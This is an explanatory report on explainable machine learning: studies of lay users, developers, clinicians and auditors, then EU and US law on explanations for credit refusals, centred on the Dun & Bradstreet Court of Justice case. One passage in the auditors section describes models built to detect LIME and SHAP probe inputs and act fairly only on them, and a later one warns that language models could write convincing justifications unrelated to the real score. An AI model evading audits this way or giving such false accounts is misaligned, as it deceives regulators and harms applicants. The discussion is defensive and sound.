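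A loan applicant has more at stake than a participant paid £1.50 for half an hour, as in the house-price study. She might read more carefully, or she might be too upset or rushed to take much in. She would not usually get three tutorial videos first. The participants were also unusually well educated. Sixt and colleagues required a degree, and nearly everyone in the house-price study had one, as did more than three quarters of those who rated counterfactuals. An explanation that these participants can follow may be too hard for many borrowers.

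The failures are therefore easier to generalise than the successes. If trained and educated people who earn money for correct answers misread highlighted concepts, we shouldn't expect untrained people to do better with the same display. Random assignment also lets us attribute a difference between groups to the explanation, even in an artificial setting. That is enough to reject a display or to choose between two, but the size of an effect measured with invented houses is a poor guide to its size for someone who needs a loan.

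## Studies of developers, clinicians and auditors

The lay users in the experiments had little at stake in the models they judged. Developers, domain experts and auditors have more at stake, and they often have knowledge that can expose a bad model or explanation. Researchers have mostly asked them which methods they use and whether these help, and less often checked whether an explanation improved their work.

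### Explanations in deployed systems in 2019

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who had no explanation tools yet and wanted them to find faults, monitor models, answer customers and pass audits. The others described what their organisations had tried.

Most organisations showed explanations to their own engineers. Of the eight examples the paper lists, five were for engineers and three were for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. None was for the people affected by the decisions. Six of the eight were feature scores, one was a counterfactual explanation, and one was a search for the smallest change that would let an image evade a content filter. None of the interviewees had deployed a method for finding the concepts a model had learned,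 though some had studied such methods.

One organisation detects drivers' facial expressions from video. Its engineers used heatmaps to check that a smile detector relied on the driver's mouth. They found that a detector for raised cheeks also relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers could use heatmaps to inspect individual false alarms, but they found no useful way to combine heatmaps from 100 million frames. A given pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next, so averaging its scores is less meaningful than averaging the importance scores for income across a lender's applicants.

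Heatmaps can highlight things that a model ignores, as they did in the planted-cue experiments, so the engineers would have to cover the mouth and rerun the cheek detector to confirm that it relied on the mouth.

The organisation that used counterfactual explanations wanted to find errors in applications to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, and show how to correct them. Checking records for mistakes is a use Wachter and colleagues had proposed. Domain experts could rule out impossible changes. The engineers also compared models by averaging the distance between records and their counterfactuals. A small average distance means that small changes would flip many decisions.

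Organisations had several reasons for not showing explanations to the people affected. Plausible counterfactuals were hard to find, some explanations risked revealing private data, and feature scores often conflicted with the views of domain experts. The organisations generally assumed that the experts were right and used these conflicts to look for faults in the model.

### Data scientists who misread the plots

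In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether developers understand the explanations they use. They watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Five used SHAP plots, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a plot of the curves shows the model itself.

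The researchers had interviewed other data scientists about common problems in their work. They built these problems into the data and the tasks, then asked questions that might reveal them.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The model learned from 1994 data, but would have to work on current data | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
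| The average age, 38, replaced some people's real ages | 4 |
| Two features both recorded education | 3 |
| Arbitrary bands replaced exact working hours | 3 |
| The same type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

The researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem, yet participants noticed fewer than three of the six on average. They still rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

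The researchers had entered a false age of 38 for a tenth of the people with high incomes, so the model's predictions spiked at that age. One participant saw the spike in the plot and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The plot was accurate about the model, but the participant misused it as evidence about how age affects income.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed 97 of them plots with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it significantly less ready for deployment. Few people in either group voiced any suspicion, and about two thirds of all participants gave the model a high rating for deployment.

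Some participants invented reasons for what the plots showed. One, looking at a genuine plot, accepted that widowed people would earn more, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit. The more experienced data scientists were less inclined to favour deployment when the plots made no sense.

Participants who used the GAM read the plots more accurately and with less mental effort than those who used SHAP. The two groups saw different models of almost equal accuracy, so the result compares two complete tools. It fits the mathematics described earlier, because a GAM's curve shows how the output would change if one feature changed, whereas a single SHAP value does not.

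### Developers in 2025 and 2026

Feature scores remain the usual choice. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. About 71 per cent worked at universities and 18 per cent in industry, so the results reflect researchers more than commercial developers. The paper also used a language model to classify 617 papers from three major machine-learning conferences.

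| Type of explanation | Survey participants who used it | Conference papers mainly about it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 70.6% | 18% |
| Concept-based | 29.4% | 31% |
| Counterfactual | 26.5% | Not counted |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 11.8% | 19% |

These figures do not fit a prediction by Preece and colleagues, who acknowledged that they might be overgeneralising. They expected developers to focus on methods that draw on a model's inner workings, because developers want to verify that they built the system correctly, and users to care more about what the system does. Convenience seems to matter a good deal. In the survey, 52.9 per cent chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented and 47.1 per cent because it was popular, while only 29.4 per cent cited rigorous research.

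In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference among 15 practitioners and researchers who work with language models and other text systems. All had used SHAP or LIME, and six had also used gradient-based methods. None named a counterfactual or concept-based method. Many of their projects involved classifying text, such as detecting hate speech, and SHAP and LIME are well suited to that task.

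The two studies seem to give conflicting results about how well these methods work. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, about three quarters of participants said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. But 11 of the 15 people interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. They complained that explanations were hard to evaluate, needed a lot of computation and were sometimes unclear to clients, and that the usual methods were impractical for very large language models. Both results could be right, since a method can help with a project without doing everything its user needs. People who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer a survey about them.

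Neither study measured whether the explanations led to better models. In the survey, 44.1 per cent of participants reported not knowing how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5 per cent had not checked whether their explanations were correct. The latter group included 14.7 per cent of all participants, who assumed their explanations were correct because they matched their expectations. Kaur and colleagues had shown that this assumption is risky.

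Asking developers whether an explanation matches their own reasoning does not test whether it describes the model correctly. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), 37 practitioners each judged six SHAP-style explanations of language models that write or summarise code. They were asked whether the scores matched their own understanding and would help them make decisions. If an explanation attributes a model's output to a function's name when the model actually relied on a comment, a developer who would have looked at the name herself might still approve of it.

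Simpler models may serve some developers better. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed nine people who used only models designed to be understandable without a separate explanation method. Seven said this had helped significantly, compared with 44.1 per cent of the main group. The sample is very small and the participants had chosen their own methods, but the result is consistent with the advantage GAMs showed in the earlier experiment.

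Methods for explaining internal states have had mixed results in the laboratories that develop them. Researchers at Anthropic swapped concepts such as "spider" and "ant" inside Claude and could identify steps in its reasoning. But Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a 2025 update in which Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and made research on them a lower priority. They also cite work by Wu and colleagues in which simple methods outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering language models.

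The negative results concern one tool, so they don't count against others, such as activation patching. Successful experiments also don't show that a laboratory relies on internal-state methods when deciding whether to release a model. Showing this would require evidence that the findings changed a decision, or revealed a danger that tests of the model's outputs had missed.

### Clinicians and other domain experts

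Developers often use domain experts as the standard for judging explanations. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1 per cent of participants had compared explanations with expert knowledge, making this the most common check. One organisation in the study by Bhatt and colleagues builds explanations for lenders. Its risk analysts review SHAP values before a model goes into use, to make sure that the model relies on the same features as a person would.

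Asking experts whether heatmaps look sensible can expose a bad model, but it is a poor way to choose between explanation methods. If a heatmap highlights a hospital tag instead of a bone, a radiologist is right to object. But the heatmap may be accurately showing that the model relies on the tag. A developer who picked the method with the most sensible-looking heatmaps might hide that problem.

The organisation that works with lenders faced such a choice when LIME gave explanations that people found unexpected. The cause may have been LIME itself, because its scores can vary with the random samples it draws. Repeating the calculation with new samples would test this. Scores that change a great deal are unreliable, but if they stay the same, the unexpected explanations may come from the model and deserve investigation.

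These studies describe clinicians mostly through what developers say about them. One data scientist told Dhaini and colleagues that clients such as doctors and patients "fear" systems that can't explain their predictions. Dhaini and colleagues also describe how an engineer struggles to interpret explanations of a model's decisions about medical texts. The engineer knows what a SHAP value is but not whether a highlighted word is medically relevant, while a doctor may know whether the word is relevant but not what a SHAP value is.

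None of this shows whether an explanation improves a diagnosis. The explanation might persuade a doctor to accept the model's answer without helping her tell when the model is wrong. Suppose a doctor choosing between two diagnoses agrees with the model 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 90 per cent of the time with them, and that these rates are the same whether the model is right or wrong.

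| Cases in which the model is right | Doctor's correct diagnoses without explanations | Doctor's correct diagnoses with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80 out of 100 | 62 | 74 |
| 40 out of 100 | 46 | 42 |

The same explanations improve the doctor's results with the good model and worsen them with the bad one. Even with the good model, she accepts 18 of its 20 wrong answers when she sees explanations, compared with 14 when she doesn't. A clinical experiment therefore needs to include cases where the model is wrong and report the results on those cases separately. It should also include a group that sees the model's answer without an explanation, because the answer alone may influence the doctor.

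### Whether expertise changes which form helps

Many studies recruit people with expertise in either the subject or machine learning, but not both, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, recruited 24 people for a study of bird identification. Six knew about both birds and machine learning, six only about birds, six only about machine learning, and six about neither.

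Every participant saw heatmaps, concept scores and prototypes, which are regions of training images that the model treats as important. Each came in four versions. The first was static, the second had a slider that hid the less important parts of the explanation, and the third showed labels or locations when the participant pointed at parts of the bird or at concepts. The fourth, the "counterfactual" version, let participants change six features of the bird, such as wing colour, and watch the explanation and the prediction change. For each version, participants had to name the parts of the bird that the explanation showed as most and least important.

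People generally preferred the pointing version to the static and counterfactual versions, and rated it the easiest for connecting the explanation to the photograph. They thought the counterfactual version gave too much information. Its six features had two values each, which made 64 possible pictures, and changing one feature could alter several parts of the explanation at once. In 61 of the 72 trials of this version, participants changed one feature at a time and restored it before trying another.

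Yet 20 of the 24 said the counterfactual version helped them understand the model's reasoning in general. Static concept scores confused 16 people, partly because the display crossed out concepts that were absent from the photograph. Six people worked out what the scores meant by changing the bird. Concepts and counterfactuals can therefore be useful together, because the concept scores describe what the model is responding to and changing the picture lets the viewer test that description.

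The study provides only weak evidence that expertise affects how confusing people find counterfactual explanations. Twelve people found the counterfactual version confusing, and five of them had little knowledge of either birds or machine learning. That would be five of the six people in that group, compared with seven of the other 18. But if expertise had no effect, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

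Panigrahi and colleagues compared the four versions but did not test heatmaps against concepts or check whether preferences differed by expertise. Their explanations were mock-ups, which let them control what people saw but meant that nobody could use the explanations to find a fault in a real model. All the participants had academic or research affiliations, and someone who had taken one course in machine learning could count as an expert in it. The results are useful for designing displays, but they don't show whether a bird expert needs a different kind of explanation from a programmer.

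### Auditors

Bhatt and colleagues report that internal risk and legal teams at banks and other financial firms audit every machine-learning model the firms deploy, because regulations require it. They cite SR 11-7, American guidance on model risk, which has three main parts: checking that a model is conceptually sound, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened.

Explanations help mainly with the first of these tasks, by showing whether the model uses sensible features, but they can't show whether the borrowers it approved repaid their loans. The firms also wanted sensitivity analyses, in which an auditor changes the inputs slightly and looks for unexpectedly large changes in the output. This only requires running the model, and it shows the effect of a change more directly than SHAP values do.

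An auditor looking for bias needs to compare many applicants, and a single counterfactual describes only one. She can change each applicant's recorded sex, keep everything else the same, and count how many decisions flip. She can also find the nearest counterfactual for each refused applicant and compare the average distance for women with that for men. The organisation that checked Medicare applications was developing a tool that would use a single algorithm to produce counterfactuals, a robustness score and a measure of fairness.

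The two tests can give different results. In the toy model, anyone who owes 15 gets the loan if they earn at least 45. Suppose all the refused applicants owe 15, and the men among them earn 41 and the women 36. The men then need to earn another 4 and the women another 9, so their distances differ. But in the flip test, changing their recorded sex changes no decisions, because the model doesn't use it.

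The flip test would also miss indirect discrimination. If the lender penalised part-time work, and more women than men worked part-time, changing only the recorded sex would still not change any decisions. To find this, the auditor has to think of examining part-time work. Preece and colleagues use the term "unknown knowns" for things outside an AI system's scope that people know more widely, including some biases. An explanation method may show that part-time work matters, but the auditor has to know that it affects women more than men.

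Feature scores are easier to combine, and the organisation that works with lenders planned to average SHAP values across groups such as refused applicants. These averages can hide opposite effects: if age adds 6 points to one applicant's score and takes 6 from another's, the average is 0. Averaging the values without their signs gives 6, which shows that age affects scores but not whose scores it lowers. An auditor would do better to compare the signed averages for younger and older applicants.

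The same organisation converted SHAP values into percentages, as in "55% of the decision was decided by your age". An auditor can't interpret such a figure without knowing what comparison it is based on. For the applicant in the toy example, income and debt each account for 50 per cent whether she is compared with her two approved neighbours or with someone who has no income or debt. But her income counts against her in the first comparison and in her favour in the second.

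An auditor can therefore establish only what her access allows. An internal team that can run the model on any input can do all these tests itself, without seeing the hidden units. A regulator who receives only the lender's explanations has to rely on the lender's honesty and its choice of method and comparison.

Moshkovitz and colleagues cite research by Slack and colleagues on attacks that fool LIME and SHAP. Both methods may run a model on artificial combinations of features that no real applicant has. A dishonest lender could build a model that recognises these combinations and treats them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. A regulator could guard against this by asking for the lender's records of actual decisions and checking whether the explanations are consistent with them.

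## What the law and lenders' practice require for people affected by decisions

An applicant cannot test a lender's model the way an auditor can, so what she learns about a refusal depends largely on what the law requires the lender to tell her. The leading European Union case on this began with a mobile phone contract.

### Ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by the specialist company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice's judgment in her case, describes the dispute that followed.

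CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to this information about automated decisions. The company had sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It replied that anything more was protected as a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the information she had received was insufficient.

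The company sent nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had done enough. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which saw clear signs that the company's information was untrue. The score the company had sent her indicated very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay ten euros a month.

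The Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. To let CK check this information, the company would also have to provide the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

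### What the Court decided

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, so the formula on the expert's list would not have been enough by itself.

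The judgment then comes close to recommending counterfactual explanations. Under it, the Vienna court could find, among other things, that it is sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Counterfactual explanations give this kind of information.

The Court gives counterfactual explanations only limited support, however. It does not name them or require them. It leaves the finding to the Vienna court and mentions variations in the data as one possibility among others. It doesn't say how many variations a company should describe, or that they should be the nearest ones. A lender might comply by giving a few examples or a table of results for different incomes. The press release, the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), sounds slightly more favourable, saying that such information "could in particular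 be appropriate", but it does not bind the Court.

Feature attributions fit this part of the judgment less well because, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved, an applicant can't in general use them to work out how a variation would have changed the result. The Court did not rule attributions out, though, and they might still form part of a longer explanation.

A single counterfactual may also fall short, because according to the judgment the explanation must let the person understand which of her personal data the system used. The toy applicant can learn from "You would have got the loan if you had earned 45" that the lender used her income, but not that it used her debt. The lender would have to add a list of the data it used.

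### "Actually applied"

The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. An explanation that is easy to understand but wrong about the system does not satisfy the GDPR.

This matters more for CK than the sentence about variations. If the real profiling produced a different result from the one she received, the company must explain the difference. A counterfactual about her data could not explain it if both calculations used the same data, because the difference would then come from the calculations themselves.

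For example, suppose a company tells the toy applicant that it gives income and debt equal weight, using the score x₁ − x₂ − 15. With an income of 40 and a debt of 15, she scores 10 and seems a good risk. But if the company actually uses x₁ − 2x₂ − 15, she scores −5. She needs to know that the real calculation counts her debt twice.

The Court of Justice rejects step-by-step descriptions, and the right to an explanation exists so that people can express their point of view and contest the decision. The Court's reference to the functioning of the mechanism therefore probably doesn't require an account of the model's internal states. The two lenders whose models make identical decisions with different hidden units could probably give the same plain account of how income and debt affect the score. A neural network with hundreds of inputs may have no principles that anyone can state so briefly.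 The Court says only that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining, so national courts will have to decide how rough a summary they can accept.

The right serves people who want to contest a decision, so the judgment doesn't require advice on how to succeed next time. Wachter and colleagues treated these as separate uses of an explanation. If an applicant learns from a counterfactual that she would have got the loan if she were ten years younger, she can't use that as advice, but it may be what her lawyer needs to contest the refusal.

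Under the judgment, a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or the court. That body decides how much CK may see, so she may not be able to check everything herself. EU law does not allow Austria to exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

This puts the judge in much the same position as an auditor. A counterfactual is convenient because the judge can have the company run the altered data and see whether the result changes. To check a claim about equal weights, someone would have to read the formula or run many more cases.

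### European rules in December 2026

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Górski (2026) explains in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the Court of Justice read this broadly in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. An agency's automated score can count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender whose staff reach their own view after looking at a score may still be outside the rule.

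The new Consumer Credit Directive closes much of that gap. Its Article 18(8) applies whenever the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask for a review. Member states must apply their national versions of these rules from 20 November 2026, so a refused borrower should be able to use them in December. Her position will be weaker in a country that is late, because a directive works through national law.

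Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a separate right to explanation. It covers decisions that rely on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and National Law Review lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

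It is unclear whether she can use this right in December 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, an online copy of the provision, gives 2 August 2026 as the date the right takes effect. The EU has since amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The adopted text (Council of the European Union, 2026) leaves Article 86 unchanged, but it postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For uses such as credit assessment, those rules now apply only from 2 December 2027.

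Article 86 probably gives the applicant nothing that she can enforce in December 2026, even if it requires only that the Act list credit assessment, which the Act already does. Under another amendment, if a high-risk system is in service before the postponed rules apply, the Act covers its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Any system that refuses a loan in December 2026 is in service before then. A private lender that leaves its system unchanged could remain outside the Act for longer, but public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

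| Right | When it applies | What the person can ask for | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied | In force |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Automated processing plays a part in assessing a consumer's creditworthiness | The logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects | Due to apply through national law |
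| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision that relies on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably no practical effect yet |

Even after 2027, Article 86 will apply only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring at all, because the credit directive applies instead. Günther and colleagues designed an Explanation Card for a loan applicant, whose right they trace to Article 86. If Górski is right, that applicant would normally have to rely on the directive. But Górski's conclusion may be too broad. A phone contract like CK's is probably not consumer credit, and if an employee made the final decision, the GDPR right might not apply either. In that case, Article 86 could apply.

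### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, whether a person or a model made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. Saying only that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

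The official interpretations of Regulation B say that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. They also allow a lender to name a factor without explaining how it counted against her, so the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. Such a list resembles a feature attribution that shows only the highest-ranked features and omits their numbers.

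Finding the principal reasons also depends on a comparison, as attributions do. For scoring systems, the interpretations describe two acceptable methods. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

Suppose a lender adds 1 point for each thousand of income, subtracts 2 for each thousand of debt, and requires 15 points. An applicant who earns 40 thousand and owes 15 thousand gets 40 − 30 = 10 points.

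| Comparison group | Average income and debt | Her income points against the average | Her debt points against the average | Principal reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed | 45 and 15 | 5 below | Equal | Income |
| All applicants | 38 and 10 | 2 above | 10 below | Debt |

The same refusal can therefore have two principal reasons, depending on the method used, and the lender may choose the method. The applicant receives a one-word reason, without the comparison used to reach it.

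She also learns less about what would have changed the decision than she would from the information the Court of Justice had in mind, because she cannot tell from "income" how much more she needed. A short list of reasons is still useful for finding mistakes. If the notice lists a missed payment that she actually made, she can dispute the record without knowing anything about the scoring formula.

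The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in circulars from 2022 and 2023. In its view, a lender can't use its model's opacity as an excuse for not giving specific reasons, and can't tick the nearest reason on a sample form if the real one is missing. The Bureau can withdraw the circulars at any time, but the duty to give specific reasons would remain, because it comes from the statute and the regulation.

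### What both forms leave to the lender

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that the European proposal and the American rule have the same weaknesses. Both kinds of explanation highlight a few features and withhold the rest. They can help an applicant only if certain assumptions hold, and she can't tell from the explanation whether they do.

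One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant who needs a higher income may have to change jobs, but a new job also shortens her time with her employer, which may lower her score. The causal recourse of Karimi and colleagues accounts for such side effects if the lender has a reliable causal model, but it may not have one.

Changing a feature can also affect her life outside the model. Taking a second job might get her the loan but leave her no time to care for a sick parent. A distance metric built from the lender's data can't measure this effect. The lender could ask her, but Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this. To give advice that respects her own priorities, the lender would have to learn a great deal about her private life and then decide for her what suits her. Few lenders are likely to hold hour-long interviews like those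 of Choudhury and colleagues.

They also worry that, because one refusal has many true explanations, a lender can choose whichever suits its interests. Suppose the toy applicant owes her 15 to the lender that refused her. She could get the new loan by repaying 2.5 or by earning another 5. Repayment would cost the lender interest, so it has a reason to give her only the explanation about her income, even though both are true.

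A regulator could reduce this power by fixing the comparison group or the distance metric in advance, or by requiring lenders to show several different counterfactuals. But more disclosure makes it easier for outsiders to reconstruct the model, and Barocas and colleagues accept that useful explanations conflict with keeping a model secret. The procedure in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment could partly resolve this conflict, because a judge or authority can examine in private what the applicant can't see. They could check whether the lender's explanations are true and how the lender selects them. This procedure protects only people who complain, though, and CK's case was still unresolved more than five years after she won a final judgment.

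The objections about infeasible changes and private lives mainly apply to explanations used as advice. They matter much less when an explanation is meant for contesting a decision, since an applicant can object to the use of her age even if she cannot change it. The lender's power to choose which features to mention is a problem for both purposes, because the lender can leave out the one feature she would have contested.

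### Justification instead of explanation

Górski objects to the whole approach. He distinguishes how someone arrives at a decision from the reasons that support it, and thinks the reasons should matter in law when a business deals with a consumer. We expect a judge to set out the facts, cite the relevant law and connect them by an argument, not to report which neurons fired while she was deciding the case. A bank that refuses a loan should give a similar argument, based on the contract and its legal duties.

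On this view, technical explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which lenders comply on paper and the consumer learns nothing she can use. Górski points to research, including his own, in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. He also draws on European guidelines that ask companies to go beyond describing the model and explain which categories of data they use, why these are pertinent, how they build a profile, and why the profile is relevant to the decision. The Court of Justice relied on the same guidelines in CK's case.

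He is right that an explanation of the model leaves something out. As the star sign example showed, a counterfactual can be accurate without giving a good reason for the decision.

Conversely, a justification without an explanation can defend a decision without revealing what caused it. A bank could write that it has a duty to lend responsibly and that debts of 15 are high for an income of 40. That would be a respectable argument for refusing the toy applicant even if the model had refused her because of her postcode. Judges can also give reasons that did not move them, as Górski acknowledges when he contrasts personal biases with the legal sources that a judge cites afterwards. The requirement to explain what the company *actually applied* rules out such a substitution, but Górski, who builds his argument on the SCHUFA case and national rulings, does not discuss it.

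To contest a credit decision, an applicant needs both a counterfactual, which identifies what the lender has to justify, and a legal standard to judge it against. Article 18(3) of the credit directive, quoted by Górski, requires lenders to assess creditworthiness on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other economic circumstances. If a counterfactual shows that a different postcode would have got her the loan, she can argue that her postcode is not information of this kind.

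This is closer to Górski's position than his title suggests, because he wants the right to explanation to include a legal justification as well as a technical account. He mostly criticizes weights, formulas and highlighted text. His criticism applies less to counterfactual statements such as "the bank would have accepted you with an income of 45", which require no mathematics, although readers may still draw wrong conclusions from them.

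He suggests that language models might write the justifications from the facts of the case and the output of explanation software, supported by a layer of logical rules. He warns that such models can present false information as fact. The danger is serious here because a model could write a convincing argument for any refusal, and the applicant and the bank's staff might both fail to notice if that argument had nothing to do with the score.

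### What lenders send

Evidence about what explanations refused applicants receive is mostly indirect. CK received a score that contradicted the decision and a remark about equal weighting. Her explanation may be worse than most, since its inadequacy is why her case reached the Court of Justice.

Górski cites a study by Kuiper and colleagues, who asked banks and supervisory authorities about explainable AI. Banks tended to prefer simpler models that were accurate enough, and used explanations mainly to improve those models rather than to inform customers. Górski says this matches his own experience, which he calls anecdotal. Bhatt and colleagues similarly found in 2019 that none of the deployed explanations they listed was for the people affected.

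According to Górski, national courts have generally held that companies need not disclose enough for a person to recalculate her own score. In practice, companies could describe the categories of data, the main factors and the role of automation, and keep the source code and exact parameters secret. An appeal court in Amsterdam and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court required only aggregate weights, which describe all cases together.

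Aggregate weights can mislead an individual. In one of Górski's examples, income has half the weight in the model as a whole, but one applicant's credit history decides her case. After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a company that sends only aggregate weights is taking a risk, because the Court of Justice interprets the GDPR as giving people a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and the result.

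In the United States, Regulation B includes a sample notice on which lenders can tick listed reasons, such as insufficient income for the amount requested. The form is an example of a lawful notice, but it doesn't show how often the ticked reason is the true one. To find that out, researchers would need the letters lenders send and enough access to the models to test whether changing the named factor would have changed the decision.
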